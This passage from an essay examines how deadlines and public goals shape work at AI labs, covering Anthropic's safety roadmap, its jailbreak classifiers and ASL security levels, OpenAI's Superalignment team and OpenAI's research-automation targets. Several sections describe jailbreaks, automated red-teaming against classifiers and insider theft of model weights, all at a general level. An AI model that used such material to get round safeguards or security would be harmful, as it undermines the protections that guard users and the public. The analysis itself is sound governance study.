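Barrett and Oborn conclude that the specification had changed from a flexible boundary object into a rigid shared one. Everyone still had the same document but could no longer change it in response to what they learned. In this case, the deadlines caused the freeze. The leader's company had a contract to deliver what the specification described, and every change risked further delay. Under that pressure, he chose to protect the document and the date at the expense of the system's usefulness.

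The deadlines' share of the blame for the failure is less certain. The project had lost several months before the leader tightened them, so the tighter deadlines may have been a response to existing trouble. The group's finance director thought the analysts were protecting their turf, and Barrett and Oborn accept that poor leadership could explain part of what happened. The study had no second team with looser deadlines for comparison.

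A schedule can also become fixed without anyone ordering it. Bansal and colleagues warn that people often treat schedules as facts outside their control, even though people made them. If nobody challenges the pace, the organisation may keep hurrying and have too little time for sound decisions.

An antenatal record widely used in Ontario avoids this because midwives fill it in as part of their work, whereas programme managers often have to update a separate chart afterwards. Researchers recorded prenatal visits by 16 midwife-client pairs, then interviewed each person separately. The form has a row for every visit and lists topics for particular stages of pregnancy. Writing down the date prompts the midwife to raise the next topic. In one visit, a midwife noted that the client was at 23 weeks and two days and went straight on to ask about a glucose test. Two or more midwives share each client's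 care, and each can see from the record what the others have done. Midwives also have an advantage over AI developers because they know roughly how long a pregnancy lasts.

### What is likely to hold inside an AI lab

The finding about frozen specifications is the most likely to carry over to AI labs, because they also develop software and what they need to build or test often changes partway through. If testers discover a new kind of attack in the fourth month of a six-month plan, a manager must choose, as the leader in Jamaica did, between keeping the plan and using the new knowledge. The Jamaican case suggests watching for the point when staff still report such discoveries but nobody acts on them. It does not show that labs should avoid deadlines, because the team also lost months early on, before it had strict deadlines.

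CommCorp also resembles a frontier developer in that its staff had to choose between technologies while disagreeing about what would be possible and when, and past trends were a poor guide. Researchers at an AI lab may disagree just as sharply about when models will be able to automate their own work. A deadline is unlikely to resolve that disagreement, but it can make them choose what to build in the meantime, if there is an option most of them can accept. If a team repeatedly postpones its review, the lab should ask whether such an option exists before setting another date.

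Sapsed and Salter's findings apply partly to frontier AI development. Anthropic gives all full-time employees an unredacted copy of its safety roadmap, but the managers in the computing corporation also had access to timelines. Access is probably not enough if the security and policy teams have no regular chance to discuss what each must do to meet a goal. The finding about distance deserves less weight today because video calls and shared documents have improved greatly since 2004, and the Danish and Indian team had already shown that a distributed project can work.

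A lab can have the theatre's clear authority internally, because an executive can name one person to maintain the roadmap and specify who must agree to a change. Nobody holds that position across rival labs, or across a lab and its regulator. The Dutch crime project is a closer model for a lab and its regulator. They could agree on what a good safety evaluation would look like and run one together whenever both had staff and a model available, without first merging their calendars.

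## Public deadlines as pressure on a lab's own staff

Anthropic publishes its safety goals partly to stop its staff from putting other work first, which can happen even when a lab has one executive in charge of its roadmap and holds regular meetings between departments. It calls the published list a "forcing function", meaning a public goal or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this work needs collaboration and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and can conflict with immediate competitive and commercial priorities.

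Outsiders can't easily tell whether a published date has this effect. The most detailed account from inside the company is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign of the RSP that introduced the roadmap. He describes how staff responded to the goals in earlier versions of the policy.

### What is on the roadmap

The roadmap covers security (preventing theft of the models and tampering with them), safeguards (preventing people from using them dangerously), alignment (keeping the models themselves from causing harm) and policy (proposals for governments). On October 19, 2026, Anthropic listed five dated goals.

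| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Propose how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 |
| Safeguards | Build a system that investigates coordinated misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with cyber attacks on some products | January 1, 2027 |
| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models | January 1, 2027 |
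| Policy | Publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 |
| Security | Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 |

None of the five is mainly about alignment. Anthropic had an alignment goal with a target date of October 1, 2026, but retired it that month while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

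Anthropic publishes the list to help its own departments coordinate and to show outsiders where safety practice is heading. A goal may serve one purpose much better than the other. For example, keeping central records of all critical development work will take effort from many teams, while a policy paper may interest lawmakers a great deal but require little from most engineers.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. If it misses one, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report. The company also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

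### Why publishing a goal might get the work done

Anthropic's documents and Karnofsky's account suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Important safety work needs several departments.
2. Those departments have other priorities, so some of them will not help enough if left alone.
3. Publishing a goal makes it common knowledge inside the company. Everyone knows about it, and knows that everyone else does.
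4. Missing a public goal is embarrassing, so leaders press their staff to meet it.

If all four are true, a small increase in each department's willingness to help can make a large difference. Suppose a safeguard needs six departments, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of doing its part. All six will do so about 12 percent of the time (0.7^6). If a public goal raises each department's chance to 95 percent, the safeguard's chance rises to about 74 percent.

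The premises hold better for some goals than for others. Anthropic writes that many of its goals, "though not all", need a company-wide effort. A team that can do the work alone may need more staff or money instead of a public deadline. A safety goal may also compete with other safety work, and pressure to meet it could then make the company less safe.

A memo to all staff could make a goal common knowledge within the lab. Publishing the goal also means outsiders may ask about it later, which makes it harder for leaders to drop it quietly. But Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from staff knowing both that a goal was public and that the leadership supported it. Anyone whose decision put the goal at risk could expect colleagues to object and perhaps take the matter to a senior manager. Those objections carry less weight if the leadership loses interest, even though the goal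 is still public.

Embarrassment is a less direct pressure because it falls on the company, while the decision to help often belongs to a busy engineer, so managers have to pass the pressure on. Karnofsky expects managers to be annoyed by a missed goal and thinks "performance reviews will reflect this". Embarrassment also depends on someone outside noticing the failure, and GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

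Anthropic does not think every safety project needs a public date. In May 2026 it declined to set a new roadmap goal for a major data retention project, because it expected other internal processes to provide enough pressure.

### Jailbreak protection: a partial success

Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first RSP and joined full-time in January 2025. His main example of a goal that worked is protection against jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help its developer has tried to block.

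The older RSP grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was largely meant to prevent people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky says the researchers prioritized this work largely because the RSP put pressure on them to make models resistant to jailbreaks.

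The classifiers were only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints when a filter blocked harmless requests and decided which customers could have exemptions. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other top priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

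The published goal was only part of what coordinated this work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of implementing the policy, took part in many of the decisions and met regularly with people from different departments. Karnofsky advised on questions from the teams. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

Karnofsky has a "strong impression" that this goal got so much attention because of the RSP, since businesses don't normally pursue goals like it. He is much less sure that the result justified the effort, and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time. Anthropic has also credited the policy with stronger safeguards, and *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had already called having a clear policy on catastrophic risks "extremely valuable". But this is the company's opinion of its own policy, and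 nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Some other AI companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic takes this as a sign of its influence, though the companies might have built such filters anyway once their models had enough knowledge of biology to be dangerous.

Having to explain its protections in public seems to have influenced how Anthropic's staff made decisions about them. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Later, when staff discussed granting an exemption or changing how a classifier worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This gave staff a reason to avoid changes they would find hard to defend, even though the report didn't forbid any.

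### "ASL-3 security": one goal, two meanings

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. According to Karnofsky, the goal led Anthropic to build up its security staff and resources faster and to put a large effort into egress bandwidth controls. These controls limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which makes files as large as model weights harder to steal.

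Staff disagreed about what "ASL-3 security" meant. Some thought it required stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one even without the bandwidth controls. In Carlile's terms this was a semantic boundary, where groups share the words but not the meaning, so staff could all know the goal was a priority and still disagree about whether the company had achieved it.

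The goal may also have drawn attention to the wrong part of security. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic invested too little in the "unsexy" side, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. The roadmap's July 2027 security goal is meant to correct this. It depends on a list of such improvements, so staff at least have something more definite to check than a label.

### ASL-4 and ASL-5: goals too far away to organise work

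The older RSP left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. Staff generally understood that they would have to protect the weights from state-backed attackers once the models reached certain abilities, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect was similar. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

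As a result, according to Karnofsky, the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Teams could gamble on "Hail Marys", projects that might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. With either approach, departments had no clear list of what they had to finish by the end of the quarter.

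The distant goals also put pressure on how staff judged risk. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, though he is not a neutral judge of that. He had little to gain by admitting the pressure, except as an argument for changing the policy.

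The pressure was like the pressure on the market forecast for CommCorp's Lightwave project, except that Anthropic was judging danger, often from ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. People under pressure can more easily reach the convenient answer when the evidence supports either one.

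### Karnofsky's three conditions

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. Jailbreak protection was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. "ASL-3 security" could be read loosely, which made it achievable but not ambitious, or strictly, which made it ambitious but not achievable. The goals for the higher levels were far from achievable. As an analogy, he says he runs a five-kilometre race faster when he is trying to beat his own record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

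A robustly beneficial goal is one the company will still be glad to have pursued if circumstances change. This is the hardest condition to check in advance. Even a goal that sounds plainly good, such as strong protection of model weights, could fall short, because the same effort might have reduced risk more if Anthropic had spread it across its other systems. When drafting the roadmap, Anthropic's staff asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was doable. They also tried to imagine situations in which they would regret committing to it.

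Karnofsky, who led the redesign, proposed these conditions, and they support the policy he designed. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and it also freed his employer from a burdensome promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on whether the company broke its word, notes that he was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. His account is more believable where it goes against his own interest, as when he accepts blame for helping to promote goals that could not be met and for overemphasizing the security of model weights. He also says he can't be confident that the new roadmap will work as a forcing function.

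When a lab asks the people who will do the work what is achievable, they have a reason to choose something easy. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a goal for automated testing of its safeguards more than two months before the target date. A reader can't tell from the completion date alone whether the goal motivated the staff or whether they set it too low.

### What psychologists have found about goals

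Experiments on goal-setting support part of Karnofsky's view. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham argued that specific, challenging goals improve performance more than telling people to do their best. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, criticise the widespread use of such goals but accept this basic result, which rests on hundreds of experiments with thousands of participants on four continents. Specific goals focus attention and help people judge their progress, while difficult goals encourage effort by showing people how far they still have to go.

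In a 2006 review of four decades of research, Locke and Latham wrote that performance rises linearly with the difficulty of a goal, as long as the person is committed to the goal, is able to reach it and has no conflicting goals. A safety goal at an AI lab can fail all three conditions. Staff may not agree that the danger is real, nobody may know how to stop a state-backed thief, and the same engineers may have a product to launch. The higher ASLs failed the ability condition, so Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals is consistent with the theory. The theory gives less support to the hope that a public goal will overcome conflicting priorities, since the relationship holds only when there are none.

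Ordóñez and colleagues argue that goals do more serious and systematic harm than their advocates admit. In one experiment they describe, students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told to correct only grammar or only content. Anthropic's security staff may have faced a larger version of this problem, if Karnofsky is right that the focus on model weights drew effort away from everything else.

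Adding more goals does not necessarily help. When participants in a stock-selection experiment had difficult goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work, they sacrificed quality, which is harder to measure. A lab that sets out to record all its development work could make the same mistake by counting the systems that produce logs and neglecting whether anyone can find a threat in the logs.

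Schweitzer, Ordóñez and a colleague found in 2004 that participants with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their performance, especially if they had narrowly missed the goal. Ordóñez and colleagues list lax oversight and financial rewards among the factors that make cheating more likely. This is a problem for the forcing-function argument, which depends on individuals facing consequences. If pay depends on performance reviews, and the reviews depend on roadmap goals that the company grades itself, the staff who assess a near miss have a reason to call it a success. Having someone outside the responsible team grade the goals would reduce the problem.

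Research is a particularly difficult case because a demanding performance goal can stop people from learning on complex tasks. Locke and Latham themselves describe an air traffic control simulation in which such a goal interfered with learning. Someone who must meet a numerical target has less reason to try an unfamiliar method that may fail. Much alignment work involves trying such methods, so a goal to run a planned set of experiments by June may suit it better than a goal to solve the problem by June.

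*Goals Gone Wild* also draws on corporate scandals and disasters, including the Ford Pinto, for which managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done. These cases are weaker evidence than the experiments because they were chosen for their bad outcomes and do not show how many companies set similar goals without harm. The experiments have their own limitation, since a student proofreading one paragraph is very different from six departments working on a safeguard for a year.

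### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a public goal of solving within four years the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. It also promised resources for a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale up its work with large amounts of computing power.

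OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that it might not succeed, which makes the four-year date a target. The promise of resources was closer to a commitment. OpenAI said that 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured would go to the problem over the next four years.

Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported from six anonymous sources that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Its computing power came from a regular budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

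The promise was also unclear. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. The table shows three interpretations, with amounts given as shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The last row gives example figures for an interpretation in which OpenAI would provide most of the promised computing power at the end.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
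|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 percent in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 percent in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

Depending on the reading, the team's first-year share could differ by a factor of 20. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without yet breaking its promise. In the announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment, a problem it expected many teams to help solve, so it might have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

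Superalignment met most of the premises of the forcing-function argument. The team depended on managers who controlled the chips, those managers had other uses for them, and everyone at the company could read the goal. The failure was also embarrassing, but only after the team had dissolved. The four-year goal had no public milestones, so outsiders had nothing to check in the first year. Leike did not say until he left that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

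Leadership support seems to have mattered more than publicity. Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said the team then lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of them thought the shortage got worse after the dispute, though one said it had existed from the beginning. It is hard to know how well the lab would have kept its promise without the dispute.

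OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganisation. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm. Working beside the staff who build new models may make it easier for the researchers to influence them, but it may also make it harder to show that safety work is short of resources, because the researchers no longer have a separate team budget to compare with the promise.

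Anthropic's roadmap has safeguards that Superalignment lacked. Its targets are months away instead of years, and the company must discuss missed goals in a report every three to six months. But the roadmap does not promise a specific amount of staff or computing power. GovAI has suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Given OpenAI's experience, such a commitment would need to specify how much each goal receives per quarter and which work counts towards it, so that a team could show a shortfall before its leaders resigned.

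## What a published date says and what it leaves out

Unclear wording weakened OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, and it also affects the company's two targets for automating AI research. The dates, September 2026 for an automated intern and March 2028 for an automated researcher, have not moved since OpenAI announced them in October 2025. But OpenAI has changed its description of what should exist by then, so anyone planning around the dates has to work out what the changes mean.

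### How the wording changed

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI presented the targets as internal dates about which "we may be completely wrong", according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research* (2025). Altman added in a post on X that the intern would be "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing for AI models.

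*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) restated OpenAI's aims on June 8. It did not mention the intern goal, which was due in three months, and it reworded the researcher goal, due in March 2028. On September 6 OpenAI declared the intern goal met and reworded the researcher goal again.

| | The intern, September 2026 | The researcher, March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" | A "true automated AI researcher" |
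| June 2026 | Not mentioned | "A significant fraction of our research" done by AI "in tandem with our own researchers" |
| September 2026 | A system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction" | An "automated AI researcher" that can work "under human supervision" |

All three versions include the phrase "automated AI researcher" and the date March 2028, but only Altman's includes the word "true". Engadget reported that he had also said "a legitimate AI researcher" on the livestream, and "legitimate" was dropped too. By September, the description included human supervision, which Altman's post had not mentioned.

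The June version also, in effect, turned the date from a target into a forecast. Building an automated researcher was still one of OpenAI's three main goals, but it no longer had a date. The date was now attached to an "internal belief" about how much research AI "may" be doing by then. In September, OpenAI attached the date to the system again.

Whether the June forecast for 2028 comes true depends on how one measures a "significant fraction". Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or about 76 percent of the combined total (3.1 ÷ 4.1). By that measure, the forecast came true within about two months. Counting ideas gives a quite different answer. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно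 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists discussing two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still credited people with most of the core ideas, and the safety researchers credited people with all of them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) interpreted the June wording as a retreat from fully autonomous research, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. A retreat is plausible, since Altman and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be dangerous. But Altman may always have meant a "true" researcher to work alongside people, as human researchers do, and his October post is too short to settle the matter.

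Legal caution may also have influenced the wording. *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, says that OpenAI confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing on the day it published the June plan, and doubts this was a coincidence. It adds that the October dates also accompanied the company's restructuring. Lawyers tend to recommend words like "belief" and "may" to a company that plans to sell shares, but the timing doesn't show that they chose the words here.

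OpenAI's September announcement doesn't mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company did not say how many chips the intern ran on, or whether it had dropped that part of the goal. It may have left this out to protect security and proprietary information, which it says it must balance against openness. The number matters because a system that runs on hundreds of thousands of chips can do far more work at once than one that runs on a few hundred, which can help a few teams. A chip supplier or a lawmaker who read the October version would have prepared for the larger system. Readers can't work out the number from the figures OpenAI did publish, because converting an agent's running time into a number of chips requires knowing how much computing each agent uses.

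### Whether the evidence measures the goal

By September, OpenAI was using "intern" to mean a system that could handle well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself.

The task length in OpenAI's definition was public more than five months before the declaration, so OpenAI did not invent the whole definition after seeing the results. In March, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) quoted Pachocki describing the intern as a system to which one could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" came later, though delegating a task already implies that a person sets it. OpenAI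 did not say in either version how many such tasks the intern should complete, how often it should succeed or how much help it could have.

The most widely quoted evidence is the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which measures running time. Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, a researcher who runs four agents side by side for a little over six hours will reach it, even if all four produce nothing useful. The figure is easy to mistake for a measure of output. Kahn (2026), for example, opened *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by saying that the agents produced more than three days of research "output" for each human day, but OpenAI had reported days of effort.

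OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, valued at the prices it charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In a November update, OpenAI reported that these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000 by October. They measure how heavily staff use the agents but not what the agents achieve.

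A survey in the same update comes closer to measuring value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. These answers are striking, even though the trade was hypothetical.

The most relevant evidence is how agents performed on the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. In the six months before the declaration, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That does not count against the claim, because the definition allows human direction and human interns need correcting too.

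The length of the tasks is a bigger problem. A few days of work means at least 16 hours, and a task of four to eight hours takes one working day at most. OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks of several days. The November figures are for short tasks too, and count only those that agents finished on their own:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
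| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a three-day task consists of three one-day pieces, and an agent has an independent 35 percent chance of completing each. Working alone, it will finish the whole task about 4 percent of the time (0.35^3). If a person checks every piece and has the agent redo bad work, raising the chance for each piece to 90 percent, the agent will finish the whole task about 73 percent of the time (0.9^3). OpenAI could truthfully say in either case that the system "can" do tasks of a few days, but a busy team would want to use it only in the second case, where the success is partly due to the supervisor.

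The classifier adds some uncertainty because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. If 100 tasks include 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 unclear results, the success rate without the unclear ones is 57 percent (40 ÷ 70), but the real rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Results also vary greatly with the kind of work. In the November update, agents succeeded alone in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but in only 25 percent of those for writing code to run and serve models. The change over time is also hard to interpret because researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

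The claim is credible. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that agents had cut the time researchers needed to test some experimental tools from several days to one. But the published figures mostly show that OpenAI's staff use agents heavily and that the agents complete many tasks of up to a day. The part about longer tasks rests on the phrase "According to our measurements". Three weeks later, Altman dropped even that qualification in a statement at the company's developer conference, reported in Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026).

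A company can settle more of this in advance, as Anthropic did with a goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's wording from February 2026. Under that wording, Anthropic would develop an internal method by January 1, 2027 that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. It would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

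In October Anthropic reported that it had compared its automated system with the bounty's best human entries on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic still graded itself, and it reported results only for its biological weapons classifiers, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. But outsiders can notice that omission because the goal named what Anthropic would test and what it would compare the result with.

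### Strategic ambiguity

A company may have good reasons to leave a phrase such as "significant fraction" undefined. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well an organisation communicates, because its members have many, often conflicting goals. Leaders can use vague language to promote what he called "unified diversity", in which people agree on an abstract statement but interpret it differently. Vagueness also makes change easier, because a leader can reinterpret a loose goal without renouncing it. It tends to protect people who already have power or a good reputation, since listeners fill the gaps according to what they already think of the speaker.

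Eisenberg called this strategic ambiguity. Unlike interpretive flexibility, it concerns the speaker's reasons for choosing vague words.

One employee may support OpenAI's goal of building automated researchers because they could help solve alignment, and another because they could produce better models sooner. The two might disagree if OpenAI published how it would divide computing power between those uses. The company could also change the goal's wording in June without telling either of them that it had abandoned the original goal. An outsider who trusts Altman will probably see the goal as sincere, while a sceptic will see it as a sales pitch.

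Researchers disagree about whether this kind of vagueness helps. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one body of work that treats it as a lasting obstacle to collective action and another that treats it as a resource. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* draws on a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency to argue that vagueness can help a public body manage competing demands and encourage a variety of creative responses.

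*The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) found that vagueness both harmed and helped a single cooperative. Vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. Vague bylaws then allowed the members to reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. A likely explanation is that people rely on job descriptions for their daily work, while bylaws have to suit circumstances that nobody foresaw. By the same reasoning, a goal for 2028 can stay vague for longer than a promise of chips for the current quarter.

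People also differ in how free they are to interpret a vague goal. *Ambiguous Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarises Annette Markham's 1996 case study of how employees at a small design company experienced vague communication from management. Staff may not feel able to express their views to people with authority over them, even when leaders are vague in the hope of encouraging many viewpoints. An OpenAI researcher who took "in tandem with our own researchers" as an assurance about jobs could not hold the company to it.

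People outside the company have to prepare for more than one meaning of the date. Suppose an independent evaluator needs 18 months to build tests for an AI system that chooses its own experiments, but only six months for one that assists human researchers. To be ready for March 2028, the evaluator would have to start in September 2026 for the first system or September 2027 for the second. The evaluator cannot tell from OpenAI's wording which system to expect. Starting in 2026 could waste a year's work, but waiting until 2027 could leave the more powerful system untested. OpenAI has neither problem, so it has little reason to clarify its wording unless the evaluator asks or a rule requires it.

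### What Anthropic withholds

A vague goal is at least worded the same for every reader, but Anthropic publishes a redacted roadmap and gives the full version to its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees who can elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic redacts the public version partly to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences.

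Security is a strong reason to leave some plans out of a published document, especially one with dates. A list of planned security improvements also reveals present weaknesses. If Anthropic announced that it would fix a particular weakness by July 1, 2027, a thief would know where to attack and how long the opportunity would last. Announcing the fix after finishing it would avoid most of this danger.

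Protecting trade secrets is also a legitimate reason for withholding plans, since a rival could copy detailed engineering plans without paying for the research. But outsiders find this reason harder to judge. They can usually see why a company would hide a weakness in its defences, but almost any internal plan could count as intellectual property, including one the company would be embarrassed to miss. Anthropic also introduces its two reasons with "including", so there may be others.

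The redactions should affect coordination inside Anthropic less than coordination with outside partners. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. A construction firm would need to know about those plans and have to get the details privately.

Outsiders are also less able to check progress. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the list of security improvements. Suppose the list has 40 items, the public can see 25 of them, and Anthropic completes 30. Those 30 could include all 25 public items or as few as 15, so an outsider would see a completion rate anywhere from 60 to 100 percent, while the true rate is 75 percent.

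Someone who has read the full version could correct that impression without revealing the hidden items. The trustees could do so, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. If it gave them the full roadmap, they could report how many of the hidden goals it had met and whether each redaction fit one of the stated reasons.

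### Dates meant to influence rivals and funders

A company can also publish a date to influence what others do. *Truth or Consequences* (2001), by Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao, examines whether some firms purposely announce "vaporware", products that arrive very late or never. In its model, a firm can gain from announcing a date it doesn't expect to meet if the date discourages a competitor from developing a rival product. The paper also analyses announcements by software firms and finds evidence consistent with some of them doing this.

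A made-up example shows how such a date can work. A competitor would have to spend $40 million to develop its product. It would earn $100 million if it had the market to itself, but only $20 million if the announced product arrived on time. If it believes the announced date with probability p, developing the product is worthwhile only when

20p + 100(1 − p) > 40, or p < 0.75.

An announcement that raises the competitor's belief from 60 to 80 percent is enough to stop the project, even if the announcer's engineers doubt the date. The tactic weakens with use because competitors learn to discount the dates of a firm that often misses them.

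OpenAI's research targets fit this model poorly. Altman warned that the company might fail. The intern was mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so rivals had no sales to lose to it. Other AI developers might also respond to the dates by speeding up instead of giving up. Investors are a more likely audience. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI was hurrying to raise money from investors in October 2026, before Anthropic's listing. A company raising money benefits if investors believe a great advance is near, whether or not it chose its dates for that purpose.

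People who propose large construction projects have a similar incentive. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 percent. They argued that honest forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, and that the errors should shrink as forecasters learn, but these forecasts had been too low for 70 years. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved.

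Honest forecasters can also produce repeated cost overruns. They may be too optimistic, or governments may tend to approve the projects with the lowest estimates. Suppose three bridges would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. A government that funds only the bridge with the lowest estimate will see a 25 percent overrun, even though the average estimate was right. A record of overruns is therefore a reason for suspicion, but proving deception requires evidence of what the forecasters knew.

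AI developers' record is still too short for a similar study. Only one of OpenAI's two dates for research automation has arrived. A developer's incentives could also push a date in either direction, since an early date may attract investors and staff while a later one may reassure worried lawmakers. Misrepresentation is harder to detect in AI, because the developer of an automated intern decides what counts as one, whereas anyone can see whether a bridge is open. A developer that wanted to mislead people might quietly lower the standard and still meet the date, so a study that looked only for delays would miss the deception.

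### Forward-looking statements and Anthropic's prospectus

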